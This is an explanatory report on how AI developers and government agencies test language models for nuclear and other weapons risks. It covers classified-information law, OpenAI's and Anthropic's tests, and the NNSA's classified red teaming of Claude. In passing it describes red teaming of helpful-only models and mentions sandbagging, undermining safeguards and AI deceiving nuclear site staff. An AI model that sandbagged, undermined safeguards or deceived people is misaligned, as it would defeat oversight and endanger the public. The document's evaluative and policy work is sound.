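# Government and classified expertise in testing AI models for weapons risks

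## Why some weapons risks are hard for a private company to test

Before releasing a new model, the larger AI developers test whether it could help someone make or use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. They do this mainly under their own policies, which set out the tests and precautions they plan to use as models become more capable. At least 12 companies had such a policy by November 2025, according to the second key update of the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), and the number had more than doubled within the year.

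A company can do much of this testing with its own staff and hired experts, but not all of it for some weapons, because governments keep part of the relevant knowledge secret and some of the skills and equipment are mainly in government laboratories. Developers have therefore sought government help. In the United States, they have worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Department of Energy responsible for nuclear weapons and non-proliferation; the department's national laboratories; and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in the Commerce Department. In Britain, they have worked with the government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI).

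Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, says it works with the NNSA because the sensitivity of nuclear weapons information makes evaluation "challenging for a private company acting alone". Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) first reported that this work began in April 2024. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, has also said that nuclear weapons work needs a classified setting. The extent to which this reason applies depends on which part of a test requires secret information, and that varies considerably by type of weapon.

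### What a test consists of

A weapons-risk test starts from a threat model, which is an account of who might misuse the AI model, what they would be trying to do, and where such people usually get stuck. The last part matters most, because help with a step that nobody finds difficult adds little to the danger, and an amateur working alone gets stuck in different places than a state laboratory does. Nuclear security experts repeatedly made the same point in workshops summarized in *Frontier AI and Nuclear Security* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the leading AI companies. They said that nobody can tell whether AI helps a thief or a saboteur without knowing which barriers have stopped such people until now.

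Testers then turn the sticking points into tasks, which range from multiple-choice questions to open-ended planning exercises and, more rarely, laboratory work. In red teaming, experts act as adversaries and try to get harmful help from the model, often over a long conversation. Other tests measure uplift, which is how much more a person can achieve with the model than with other available tools such as web search. Testers usually give one group the model and another only the internet, then compare what the groups produce. If the model refuses to answer, testers learn little about its abilities, so developers often run these tests on a helpful-only model, a version without trained refusals.

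Someone then has to mark the results. Markers need reference answers that set out what a correct response contains, and enough expertise to recognize correct responses that the reference answers don't cover. An unqualified marker can mistake fluent nonsense for a dangerous answer or miss a correct answer because it is terse. Finally, the developer needs to set a threshold in advance, so that it is obliged to act if the model reaches it. For example, it might delay the release or add a classifier, a separate AI system that labels conversations as harmful or benign.

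Secret knowledge can matter at each of these steps. The Frontier Model Forum reports that developers who lack realistic information about threats and weak points struggle to map the pathways to harm, design useful tests and set meaningful thresholds. The Forum's workshops dealt with theft from civilian nuclear sites and sabotage of them. The organisers chose that scope partly because progress on weapons development would have required extensive nuclear expertise and highly classified information. The difficulties the Forum reports therefore concern what is probably the more accessible part of the nuclear problem.

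The remaining parts of a test are the reference answers and the marking. A sixty-year-old experiment that didn't involve AI shows the difficulty of both more clearly than any recent test.

### The Nth Country Experiment

In the spring of 1964, the nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore, California, assigned two physicists with new doctorates to design a nuclear weapon using only open sources. A third joined in 1965, and one of the original pair left the following year. Analysts then worried about which country, the "Nth", would be next to acquire the bomb, but the laboratory's exact reasons for the project remain unclear. The National Security Archive (2025), a research institute that collects declassified documents, has compiled the records the government has released about the project.

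Two of the rules bear directly on AI testing. The physicists had to avoid all contact with classified material, but the laboratory still gave them Q clearances, which cover nuclear weapons secrets, because any design they produced would legally be secret from the moment it existed. They could communicate with their oversight committee only in writing. James Frank, the veteran weapons designer who compiled the project's report, explained that the managers wanted to prevent leaks through "raised eyebrows or surprised expressions".

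The work took about three years, though the laboratory had planned for one. The physicists finished with a complete design on paper, and the laboratory concluded that a government with limited resources could produce a credible weapon design without access to secrets. The designers were confident in their work but could not confirm it themselves. They learned whether the weapon would have worked only after their final briefing at Livermore, when Frank told them it would have made "a pretty impressive bang".

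The experiment had nearly all the parts of a weapons-risk test for a language model, with physicists in the model's place. The threat model was a small state with modest means and no access to secrets, and the task was to produce a credible design. Frank and his colleagues used their years of classified experience to supply the reference answers and mark the work. Because no device was exploded, it is hard to see who else could have judged the design with any authority. The experiment seems to have lacked a threshold, since the released records describe briefings to the CIA, the State Department and other agencies but no decision that depended on the result.

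The episode shows less than people sometimes conclude from it. When an audience member asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested not, because these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs. He also thought that understanding is much harder to hand over than blueprints. Scholars now discuss this as tacit knowledge, meaning practical skill that people learn by doing and can hardly write down. The team also built nothing, and the National Security Archive considers access to nuclear material, rather than design knowledge, the most significant barrier to proliferation.

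Officials have kept the details secret ever since. Frank told his audiences that the only unclassified facts were that the team had used open sources and that it had succeeded. When Energy Department reviewers released the reports decades later, they blacked out even the list of public literature the physicists had read.

### Classified information and Restricted Data

Executive Order 13526, issued in 2009, currently governs most classified information in the United States. Officials decide which government information needs protection and mark it Confidential, Secret or Top Secret, depending on how much damage its release could do. To see it, a person must have a security clearance, which follows a background investigation, and a need to know that particular information. The order applies only to information that the government produces, owns or controls, so an alarming discovery by a chemist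 at a private firm is not automatically classified.

Nuclear weapons data has its own legal category, called Restricted Data, under the Atomic Energy Act of 1954, which built on a 1946 act. The category covers all data on the design, manufacture or use of atomic weapons, the production of special nuclear material (chiefly plutonium and enriched uranium), and the use of that material to produce energy, except what the government has declassified or moved to another category. This information is secret from the moment it is created, no matter who creates it or what sources they use. Lawyers call this doctrine "born secret" or "born classified" because nobody has to mark the information for it to be secret.

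The federal regulation *Nuclear Classification and Declassification* (2018) is more qualified than that phrase suggests. New information that fits the definition of Restricted Data is treated as such until the Energy Department's director of classification rules on it. The director must consider, among other things, whether the information would help terrorists or set back non-proliferation, and whether it is so widely known that classifying it would discredit the classification system. If significant doubt remains about whether to classify the information, the director cannot classify it. Detailed weapon designs are presumed classified, while basic physics, chemistry and biology are presumed unclassified, as are general descriptions of how plants produce nuclear material.

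A separate provision covers information that private people generate outside any government contract. Only the Secretary of Energy or the Deputy Secretary can classify it, in writing, and the department must then publish a notice. It is not obvious how this fits with secrecy from birth, so until one of these officials acts, a company that has produced something sensitive may not know whether that information is already classified.

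The best-known attempt to enforce the doctrine came in 1979. Howard Morland had interviewed scientists and officials and used unclassified material to write an article for the magazine *The Progressive* about how the hydrogen bomb works. The Energy Department sued to stop publication. It argued that although the information was public, the article was dangerous because it set out concepts "never heretofore disclosed in conjunction with one another". Judge Robert Warren, with some apprehension, granted a preliminary injunction. The government later dropped the case as moot, so no higher court decided whether the doctrine is compatible with the constitutional protection of free speech.

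Zhang and Henderson, in *AI "Born Secret"?*, apply the *Progressive* case to language models, which can combine scattered public material much as Morland did. They see a high chance that courts would hold a model liable for communicating Restricted Data even if it had only synthesised public sources. The case is weak support for that forecast, because it produced only one preliminary order, from one trial judge, against a single identified article. The criminal provisions they describe also require an intent to injure the United States, or reason to believe that someone will use the data to do so. Zhang and Henderson suggest that a developer's own public warnings about CBRN risks could help to show such a reason. If courts agreed, companies that discuss these risks openly would be more exposed to prosecution.

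### Former weapons scientists and the model's own answers

A company could hire retired weapons designers who may well know the answers, but they cannot lawfully pass them on. Section 2277 of title 42 of the US Code applies to anyone "being or having been" a federal employee, a contractor or a contractor's employee, according to the official text on GovInfo. If such a person knowingly gives Restricted Data to someone without authorisation, the penalty is a fine of up to $12,500, according to FindLaw's *Disclosure of Restricted Data*. Section 2274 covers anyone who holds Restricted Data, "lawfully or unlawfully", and allows life imprisonment for disclosing it with intent to injure the United States or to give a foreign nation an advantage, according to CustomsMobile's *Communication of Restricted Data*.

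A former weapons designer can disclose secrets just by marking a model's answers right or wrong. If a company gives a retired designer 200 answers and asks only for ticks and crosses, each tick on a sensitive point confirms a secret, and the marked answers give the company an answer key. Livermore's managers similarly worried that a raised eyebrow could give information away. The Code of Federal Regulations forbids people with access to Restricted Data to confirm the technical accuracy of suspected Restricted Data in the open literature, on the ground that a comment can do more damage than the publication did. The rule covers people "with access", which may leave out someone whose clearance has lapsed, but section 2277 would still apply to them.

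Such people can still write questions from public material, explain in general terms which stages of a project tend to fail, and spot plain errors in published science. But they cannot certify that a model has got the secret parts right, which is nearly the whole purpose of testing for the gravest nuclear risks. Getting clearances for the company's own staff would not solve the problem, because a clearance requires a government sponsor and a government reason. Cleared staff would also still have to work in approved rooms on approved computers, with a copy of the model running there. The NNSA tested Claude in a Top Secret environment for this kind of reason.

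If a test draws a correct and sensitive piece of weapon design out of a model, that output may itself be Restricted Data, even though nobody at the company ever had access to classified information. The transcript would then be stored on ordinary servers, and employees without clearances would have read it. Sending it to an outside expert to assess could count as unlawful communication, as could including it in the system card, the developer's published report on a model's tests and safeguards.

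A cautious company might respond by avoiding the hardest questions, but its tests would then miss the most dangerous topics. The company also can't easily find out where those topics begin, because the Energy Department's classification guides specify which topics are secret, and the federal rule limits even the unclassified guides to people with a need to know.

Testing before release matters more for open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. A developer can add a filter to its own service after finding a problem, but it cannot recall weights that people have already downloaded. Zhang and Henderson think that the weights might be "born secret" if the public could retrieve nuclear weapons information from them, whereas for a model behind a company's filters perhaps only the outputs would be. They want the government to publish clear thresholds and a regular procedure for evaluation.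 They argue that private conversations with officials might serve a handful of large companies, but not the smaller developers whose models will reach the same level later.

### What a government may hold

"Government expertise" covers three things that a developer may need for different reasons. Secret facts, such as the details of a weapon design, mostly affect the reference answers and the marking. Specialist skill and facilities, meaning people who have done the work and buildings where they can do it safely and legally, determine which tasks a tester can run. Government intelligence about real adversaries, including who has tried to obtain these weapons, how far they got and what stopped them, informs the threat model and the threshold.

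| | Nuclear and radiological | Chemical and biological |
|---|---|---|
| Secret facts | Restricted Data covers most details of weapon design and material production; radiological devices involve fewer such secrets | Journals and textbooks contain much of the science; some records of past weapons programmes and some defensive research remain classified |
| Skill and facilities | The weapons laboratories hold most of the practical experience | Universities and companies have many qualified people; work with the most dangerous agents needs special laboratories, many of them governmental |
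| Intelligence about adversaries | Attempts to obtain material; weak points at nuclear sites | Past attempts by states and groups, and the steps at which they failed |

A private company is in a much better position to test for risks in biology and chemistry. No law makes a virology finding secret from the moment it is made, and the company can hire people with doctorates in the field, have them write questions and reference answers, and keep the marked results. Tacit knowledge is harder to test. Whether a novice can carry out a laboratory procedure with a model's help depends on manual skill as well as factual knowledge, so the test requires a laboratory, participants, supervisors and safe substitutes for the dangerous materials. Some private organisations can provide all of these, but a government laboratory may be able to run the test with greater skill or with more hazardous agents.

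Radiological weapons spread radioactive material without a nuclear explosion. They are hard to group with nuclear weapons because hospitals and industry use radioactive sources every day and much of the relevant science is public. Secrecy applies more to how sites protect their material and who has tried to obtain it.

Even for nuclear weapons, the case for testing models against secret facts is open to challenge. The Frontier Model Forum holds that malicious actors are limited mainly by access to high-quality nuclear material rather than by hazardous knowledge, so it may make more sense to focus on the physical and digital security of nuclear sites than on the capabilities of AI models. This is persuasive for a terrorist group, which could do little with even a perfect design if it had no material. The argument is weaker for a state that already has reactors or enrichment plants, which is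 much closer to the case Livermore set out to study. The Forum also represents the companies that would have to pay for testing and act on the results, so its case for focusing on nuclear sites instead of models deserves some caution.

Governments can share some of what they know with developers in less detail. The Forum believes that nuclear specialists can describe credible threats without revealing sensitive details, and it hopes to design shared tests that use no classified information. The Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation (VCDNP), which ran the workshops with the Forum, recommends permanent channels between developers and the nuclear security community. This would help most with the threat model. It would help less with marking, because experts are often not allowed to say what would be useful. A company that receives a partial account also has no good way to judge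 how much is missing.

### Three questions for any case

Three questions are worth putting to any test in which a government takes part.

1. Could the developer have done the test alone, or with experts it could hire, and done it about as well? If so, need does not explain the partnership, and other motives come into view, such as credibility with the public or good relations with regulators and government customers.
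2. What did the government supply? It may have brought secret facts, skill and facilities, or intelligence about adversaries. It may also have brought little beyond its name.
3. Did the result change anything, whether a release date, a safeguard or the developer's own estimate of the risk? Outsiders will often find this the hardest to answer, since the people who know what a classified test found are not free to publish it.

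## Nuclear risk tests without classified access

A developer without access to nuclear secrets can still test its models on the large body of public nuclear science. OpenAI did so in early 2025 and published the results, warning that they did not cover the whole problem. In April 2025 it stopped holding its models to a nuclear threshold. It has given two separate reasons: much of the necessary knowledge is classified, and a would-be bomb maker faces physical barriers that a chatbot cannot remove.

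### OpenAI's tests in early 2025

In the first version of its Preparedness Framework, a 2023 policy on severe risks, OpenAI graded four kinds of risk from low to critical: cybersecurity, persuasion, model autonomy, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats. The company could release a model only if its grade was medium or lower once safeguards were in place. Nuclear and radiological weapons therefore counted towards a grade that could, at least on paper, stop a release.

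OpenAI (2025) reported three nuclear and radiological tests in its January system card for o3-mini, a small reasoning model. In the first, ten specialists recruited by Scale, an outside contractor, held free-form conversations with a helpful-only version of the model and looked for places where it could help create a weapon. Beforehand, they trained on the framework's risk grades and took a 20-question quiz. They rated 61 of the 123 conversations low risk, 54 medium and 8 high. Later expert reviews lowered all eight high ratings. The release version mostly refused the same prompts, and all its responses were rated low.

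OpenAI does not explain why the reviewers lowered those eight ratings. The reviewers may have found clear errors, or decided that the information was too easy to find elsewhere. But if a rating depended on whether the model had got a secret step right, they could not legally tell the company. The same problem probably affected an earlier round of tests on the o1 model. OpenAI found nine specialists for that round through a senior member of its national security team, and screened them for experience in industry and government.

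The other two tests were multiple-choice, and Jake Hecla, a nuclear security fellow at MIT, wrote the questions for both. One set has 222 questions on nuclear engineering, emphasizing topics that matter for non-proliferation. The other has 87 harder questions that require tacit knowledge, extra calculations or connections between fields. OpenAI had found that o1 did about 20% better than the older GPT-4o on the first set. o3-mini did about as well as o1 on that set and about 10% worse on the harder one.

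In February 2025 OpenAI gave both question sets to deep research, a system that searches the web and writes reports. It scored 74% on the harder set, the highest score of any model compared, and about 3% above o1 on the general set. The questions had never been online, so deep research could not have found them there with their answers.

The differences between models are small. On 87 questions, a 10% gap is at most nine questions, and OpenAI warned in both cards that its confidence intervals could be too narrow. A bigger weakness is that the company reported no human expert score on either set and no score at which it would have considered a model dangerous. Several of the biological tests in the same cards did have expert scores. The nuclear tests also received no separate grade. o3-mini's medium grade for CBRN was the same as its grade for chemical and biological threats, and it is unclear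 what nuclear result would have changed the CBRN grade.

OpenAI acknowledged that the main limitation of its testing was that it had used no US classified information or Restricted Data. It therefore could not properly assess certain steps in making a weapon, and it said that a comprehensive evaluation would require the Department of Energy's involvement. Based on the unclassified evidence, it concluded that neither model could meaningfully help someone develop a nuclear or radiological weapon.

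The strength of this conclusion depends on how well the models did. If a model fails questions that an ordinary specialist can answer, it probably can't supply the secret parts either, so low scores on public material are reassuring. High scores are much less informative, because the answer key covers only public knowledge. A model that scored 100% might have learned nothing beyond the textbooks or might have worked out a good deal more, and the test could not distinguish the two. Deep research scored 74% on the harder set, so OpenAI still had some room before the test stopped being informative, but perhaps not much.

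### The move to a research category

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the second version of the policy, the company tracks a capability most closely only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

1. **Plausible.** It is possible to identify a causal path from frontier AI to severe harm in that area.
2. **Measurable.** OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
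3. **Severe.** A plausible threat model leads to severe harm, which OpenAI defines as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage.
4. **Net new.** Nobody could achieve the outcome at that scale, at that cost or with that type of actor using existing tools, such as those of 2021, without frontier AI.
5. **Instantaneous or irremediable.** People feel the harm immediately, or it becomes inevitable because no feasible remedy exists.

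OpenAI kept biological and chemical risk on its tracked list and moved nuclear and radiological risk to a new list of "research categories", for capabilities that could contribute to severe harm but do not meet all the criteria for tracking. It explained that the information and expertise needed for a working nuclear weapon are extensive and classified. It added that a bomb maker would need specialised equipment and fissile material (which can sustain a nuclear chain reaction), and that the law controls both the information and the equipment.

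OpenAI did not say which of its five criteria nuclear risk fails. It can hardly be the severity or speed of the harm. The point about classified information suggests that the problem is measurability, and OpenAI describes some research categories as needing more work before it can measure them rigorously. The point about fissile material has more to do with plausibility, since help with a design is of no use to someone who can't get the material. If the physical barriers are high enough, testing models for nuclear risk matters little, but otherwise someone else needs to do the testing that OpenAI can't do without classified access.

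The move changed what OpenAI commits to do. For a tracked category, OpenAI tests every major release, and it must have adequate safeguards in place before it releases a model that reaches the "High" threshold. For a research category, it promises to develop threat models, improve its measurement methods and share summaries where feasible. The nuclear entry describes the worrying capability only in general terms, as enabling a radiological threat, or enabling or greatly speeding up a nuclear one without detection. If a model had this capability, the potential response would be to strengthen safeguards in consultation with the US government. OpenAI continued training its models to refuse dangerous weapons questions and testing those refusals. Such tests help show whether a safeguard works, but they don't measure how much a person could gain by getting around it.

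This approach is defensible because a threshold that a company cannot measure offers false comfort, and OpenAI was at least frank about the problem. But under these rules, a risk can lose its threshold because it is hard to measure, even when it is among the most severe.

The change also went further than the stated reasons support. Those reasons concern nuclear weapons, but the change included radiological weapons, which involve fewer secrets and need no fissile material. Only two of the topics listed for the 87-question set were directly about making a nuclear explosive or its material. Most of the others concerned radioactive sources and sabotage, which OpenAI had already found a way to ask about.

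On 28 May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how the company meets California's frontier AI law and the European Union's code of practice (OpenAI, 2026). Its nuclear passage repeats the 2025 text almost word for word, including the statement that nuclear weapons development "cannot be fully studied outside of a classified context". OpenAI again says it plans to engage with national security stakeholders, but it does not report what any earlier talks produced.

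This document sets a much lower threshold for harm, covering risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths, or $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. A radiological device could plausibly do that much damage by contaminating part of a city. Yet OpenAI defines the upper two tiers of its CBRN scale only by biological and chemical threats, so it states no level at which nuclear or radiological help would count.

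OpenAI also says that it has sometimes treated a model as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule this out. It says it can't fully study nuclear risk, so presumably it can't rule that out either, but it has no nuclear threshold to treat as crossed. The justification for this difference has to come from the physical barriers rather than the difficulty of testing, because in other areas OpenAI responds to uncertainty with more caution.

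The company's recent system cards follow the same pattern. The Preparedness section of OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (July 2026) covers biology and chemistry, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. It also includes updates on two research categories, undermining safeguards and sandbagging (deliberately underperforming in tests), but no nuclear or radiological test. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) rates the same three tracked categories. Both models are far more capable than deep research, but these ratings don't show how they would do on the questions where deep research scored 74%. Publishing new scores on the old question sets would be a modest step and would reveal no secrets.

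### The Vienna workshops on theft and sabotage

If material is the real obstacle, it is more useful to ask whether AI makes material easier to obtain. The Frontier Model Forum examined this question in 2025 in online and in-person workshops with the Vienna Center for Disarmament and Non-Proliferation. The workshops set aside weapons design because of its secrecy. Participants considered the two most serious outcomes at civilian sites to be theft of nuclear material in a form and quantity that someone might use in a device, and sabotage that severely harms people and the environment.

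The Forum published its findings in January 2026. It expects AI mainly to speed up existing threats rather than create new ones, and it considers the nuclear field better protected than biology or cybersecurity. Nuclear sites have layers of independent defences, so an intruder has to defeat several, and the most sensitive material gets the strongest protection. Operators also withhold details of site layouts, transport schedules and security systems to make it harder for attackers to choose a target and make a workable plan.

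AI seems most likely to weaken this last protection. The experts identified three abilities that could matter: combining scattered public information to find a site's weak points, developing and refining attack plans, and deceiving staff with convincing false messages or data. The civil nuclear industry has long been fairly open with the public about safety and operations. The Forum suggests that this openness may have been less risky when people had to request documents and work through them by hand.

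These findings are preliminary and rest on expert discussion rather than trials with models, but they help explain why a good test is hard to design. None of the three abilities is specific to nuclear sites, and the Forum finds it difficult to identify nuclear security knowledge that is dangerous by itself, as some biological or chemical knowledge is. So a developer can't just write 200 questions about theft from a nuclear site and count the correct answers.

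Some testing relevant to nuclear risk may already happen as part of cybersecurity testing. In its cybersecurity work on GPT-5.6, OpenAI prioritized three attack scenarios, including an intrusion into industrial control systems. A model's skill at such intrusions would be relevant to sabotaging a nuclear plant, as well as a chemical works or a power grid.

Secrecy remained a problem even though the workshops left out weapons design. The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that much of the critical information about security procedures, weak points and threat scenarios is sensitive or classified, depending on the country and the site. A developer testing whether its model could help someone rob a real facility would again lack the reference answers, and the people who have them could not grade the test freely.

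A single government agency can hold most of what a developer would need to know about American weapons, but the details of civilian site security are spread among operators and regulators in many countries. A partnership with one government would leave out most of those details. Testers could perhaps use plans for an invented facility, which would fit the Forum's hope for shared tests without secret information. They would learn how well a model can plan against a realistic site, but not whether any real site is vulnerable.

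### Whether the missing tests matter

One response is that the gap hardly matters, because the main obstacles to building a nuclear weapon are physical. The Forum's claim that material is the principal bottleneck supports this view, as does OpenAI's argument in the deep research card that facilities for enriching and reprocessing nuclear material are expensive, tightly controlled and hard to hide. The Nth Country Experiment also supports it to a degree. If its physicists could produce a credible design from open sources, secrecy about design was perhaps never the main obstacle, and a model that supplied the same knowledge would change less than people fear.

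The argument that material is the bottleneck is strongest for terrorist groups, but even there it rests on expert judgement, since neither the Forum nor OpenAI cites a study that measures how much each obstacle contributes. It also treats material and knowledge as more separate than they are. A thief needs to know how a site protects its stock. A state that makes its own material faces a hard engineering problem, and much of the knowledge that would help is Restricted Data. So a state's difficulty in getting material is partly a lack of knowledge about how to produce it. The argument is weak for radiological weapons, because their materials are in everyday use.

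The barriers may also weaken as models improve. Seven months after the Forum published its findings, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, its highest level. With the right tools and access, the model can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Many nuclear sites keep their critical control systems off outside networks, which should stop most remote attacks. OpenAI's expert-led tests were also on browsers and operating systems, not power stations. But the Forum's judgement that the nuclear field is well protected relies partly on digital defences. Somebody has to recheck that judgement as models advance, which requires the kind of test that the argument was supposed to make unnecessary.

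People outside government can learn a good deal about how much the gap matters, although they can't tell how close a model has come to a secret answer they have never seen. They can see whether a model fails on public material and test its planning against invented sites. A government can also publish its conclusion without the details behind it, as officials did with the Nth Country Experiment.

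This view probably also assumes that governments know more than they do. A weapons laboratory can judge whether a model's answer about a design is correct. It will find it much harder to judge how much that answer would help a particular group, because that depends on the group's money, skill and access to material. The Frontier Model Forum calls it inherently difficult to determine whether frontier AI could substantially increase nuclear risks, and it does not limit that remark to private companies. A developer with classified access could find out whether its model gets the secret parts right, but it would still have to estimate who could use them.

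## The NNSA's tests of Claude in a Top Secret cloud

Anthropic dealt with the secrecy problem by letting the government run the nuclear tests. NNSA staff questioned Claude on a classified system and gave the company only a filtered account of their findings. This avoids most of the legal obstacles to testing a model against nuclear secrets, but outsiders, and to a large extent Anthropic itself, have to trust the NNSA's account of the results.

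### How the tests work

Anthropic told Axios that the NNSA had been red teaming Claude since April 2024, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, published in November of that year, dates the formal partnership from February 2024. Perhaps the two sides signed an agreement in February and began testing in April.

The first model the NNSA tested was Claude 3 Sonnet. It then tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released in June 2024, under a pilot programme that ran until February 2025. In August 2025, Anthropic said that the evaluations were continuing. It is less clear which later models the NNSA tested. The Opus 4.5 system card describes a partnership to evaluate Anthropic's models in general, but its nuclear section doesn't state whether the NNSA tested Opus 4.5.

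Anthropic used its partnership with Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, to prepare Claude for government use. The model ran in a Top Secret environment, which Anthropic believes was a first for a frontier model. NNSA staff questioned it there to see whether someone could misuse it to develop a weapon. According to Anthropic's *Progress from our Frontier Red Team* (2025), the company shared what it had learned about finding and reducing risks in the other CBRN fields, and the NNSA adapted those methods to nuclear weapons.

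The NNSA gives Anthropic only "high-level metrics and guidance", according to the company. After about a year of testing, it also gave Anthropic a list of warning signs at a classification level the company could receive. The list became the basis for a classifier that detects worrying nuclear conversations.

This division of labour solves the problem that a retired weapons designer could not. Cleared staff can ask questions that draw on classified knowledge, mark Claude's answers and keep the transcripts on an approved system. If Claude produces sensitive weapon design information, nobody without a clearance has to read it. Anthropic learns roughly how the model did without receiving the correct answers.

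The drawback is that Anthropic's engineers, who know the model best, can't see how it failed. In its own CBRN tests, Anthropic gives the model software tools, studies the cases where it does badly and rewrites the prompts. It uses helpful-only versions where necessary and reports the highest score any version achieved. These steps matter because a poorly prompted model looks safer than it is. Anthropic doesn't say whether the NNSA takes the same steps, and its engineers could hardly check from a summary.

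It is also unclear whether the testers could enter nuclear secrets into the system, because approval for Top Secret material does not necessarily extend to Restricted Data, the category that covers those secrets. On 30 June 2026 NNSA (2026) announced a cloud environment, built with Amazon, for Restricted Data at the Secret level, and described it as the first with "enterprise authorization" for such data. The system that held Claude in 2024 may have had a narrower approval to handle Restricted Data. If it didn't, the testers could have used their knowledge to judge Claude's answers, but they would have had to keep Restricted Data out of their questions.

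### Why each side wanted the tests

Marina Favaro, who led Anthropic's national security policy, told Axios in November 2024 that the federal government has "unique expertise" for evaluating certain national security risks. Wendin Smith, the NNSA official responsible for counterterrorism and counterproliferation, said the same of her agency and called such testing a national security imperative. In October, President Biden had issued a memorandum calling on the Energy Department, the NNSA's parent agency, and other agencies to test AI in classified settings, but the NNSA's work with Claude had begun six months earlier.

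Anthropic also had commercial reasons. Axios pointed out that developers were racing for government contracts, and that a week earlier Anthropic had launched a partnership with Amazon and the data company Palantir to offer Claude to US intelligence agencies. A model that has already run in one Top Secret environment is presumably easier to sell into another. Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats* described the purpose of the NNSA partnership as finding ways to deploy Claude safely in such environments, which is a different aim from testing whether it could help someone build a bomb.

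These motives are compatible with a real need for the NNSA's help. But that need doesn't explain why Anthropic, as it acknowledges in the Opus 4.5 card, ran no nuclear tests of its own. Like OpenAI, it could have tested its models on public nuclear science and published the scores, giving outsiders at least some idea of what Claude knew.

### What is public about the results

Anthropic did not disclose the pilot's findings. In 2024 it told Axios that it planned to share them with scientific laboratories and other organisations so that they could run their own tests. By November 2025 it said that it does not publish the results of the NNSA's evaluations. Anthropic has publicly described the partners, the secure setting, the first two models and the general purpose. It has not given a score, the number of testers or questions, or the standard the NNSA used to decide that an answer was dangerous.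 It also has not said whether anyone compared people using Claude with people using only a search engine, so the public cannot know whether the tests measured uplift or just knowledge.

Two published statements that might look like nuclear findings do not show how Claude did on the nuclear tests. In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that its models fell short of the thresholds at which it would consider them to pose substantially elevated national security risks. The post mentions the NNSA's work, but the evidence it presents is about cybersecurity and biology. In a passage about biology, the Opus 4.5 card mentions third-party red teaming that found some increase in risk, though not enough to require more protection.

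The list of warning signs is not much more informative. It shows that, after a year of questioning Claude, NNSA staff could describe a worrying conversation. They might have written much the same list even if all of Claude's answers had been useless.

There is no public sign that an NNSA result delayed or changed the release of a model. The first tests could not have done so, because Claude 3 Sonnet was already on sale when they began. The NNSA was still testing Claude 3.5 Sonnet months after its release. By contrast, Anthropic says that the American and British AI institutes tested its models before release, and that it used their analysis when deciding which safety level Claude 3.7 Sonnet required. It doesn't say this about the NNSA in the same post. The only change it attributes to the NNSA's work is to its safeguards, through the classifier.

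### Nuclear thresholds in Anthropic's policies

For much of this period, Anthropic's main safety policy, the Responsible Scaling Policy, had a threshold that covered nuclear weapons. The version adopted in May 2025 set two capability thresholds for CBRN weapons as a group. The lower threshold was for a model that could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, to create, obtain and deploy such weapons. The higher one was for a model that could substantially help a state programme with moderate resources.

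In November 2025 Anthropic concluded that Opus 4.5 did not cross the higher threshold. The reasons it gave were all about biology. It said it relied on partners to assess chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Its conclusion on nuclear weapons therefore presumably rested on whatever the NNSA had told it. Anthropic normally has one internal team write a report on a model's capabilities and a second team criticise it, before the chief executive and another senior officer decide on the safety level. For nuclear risk, the second team would have had little to criticise beyond the NNSA's summary.

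The third version of the policy, adopted by Anthropic in 2026, has a narrower scope. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research institute GovAI, describes the policy's weapons thresholds as chemical and biological. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, published in June, uses almost the same wording for the lower threshold as the Opus 4.5 card did, but omits radiological and nuclear weapons. Its summary gives conclusions on chemical and biological weapons, cybersecurity, automated AI research and the model's own potential for harmful behaviour, but not on nuclear weapons, and its contents list has no nuclear section.

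Anthropic's commitments still include some coverage of nuclear risk. In December 2025 it published a separate compliance framework for California's frontier AI law, which it says covers radiological and nuclear threats and sorts model capabilities into tiers. The June 2026 card refers to this framework repeatedly, but its summary doesn't place the new models in a nuclear tier. Anthropic had called Mythos 5 its most capable model, so readers might reasonably have expected the company to state in the card whether the NNSA had seen it.

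Anthropic therefore ended up with no nuclear threshold in its main policy, much like OpenAI. This is harder to understand in Anthropic's case because the company had found a way to get the risk studied in a classified setting.

### The tests after the 2026 dispute

On 27 February 2026, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The company had refused to give the Pentagon unrestricted use of Claude and wanted assurances that the military would not use it for mass domestic surveillance or to fire weapons without human involvement. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth also designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. Agencies had six months to phase out Anthropic's products.

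In *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA* (Salem, 2026), an NNSA spokesperson gave the most direct statement about the consequences for nuclear work: the Energy Department was reviewing "all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology". That wording is broad enough to include the tests, but it doesn't settle whether questioning a model to find out if it is dangerous counts as using it. *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) found that federally funded laboratories did not know whether they could keep using the model. FedScoop reported that the Treasury, NASA and other agencies had stopped using Anthropic's tools or planned to.

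The six months ended in late August 2026, and it remains unclear whether the nuclear tests continued. Some classified testing of Anthropic's models did continue during the dispute. In June an unnamed US official told the Associated Press that intelligence agencies had worked with the company to test its Mythos model on highly secure government computer systems, where it found weaknesses within hours. *Anthropic’s Mythos model found vulnerabilities in classified US government systems, official says* (Finley, 2026) describes this as recent cooperation despite growing tension. The testing shows that an agency could work with Anthropic when it wanted to, but the tests were about cybersecurity and the report doesn't mention the NNSA.

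The uncertainty matters because Anthropic had no tests of its own for nuclear risks, at least as of November 2025. If the NNSA stopped testing, Anthropic would still have the classifier and its experience from the earlier rounds. But those rounds involved much weaker models, and Anthropic could infer almost nothing about Mythos 5 from a reassuring result for Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

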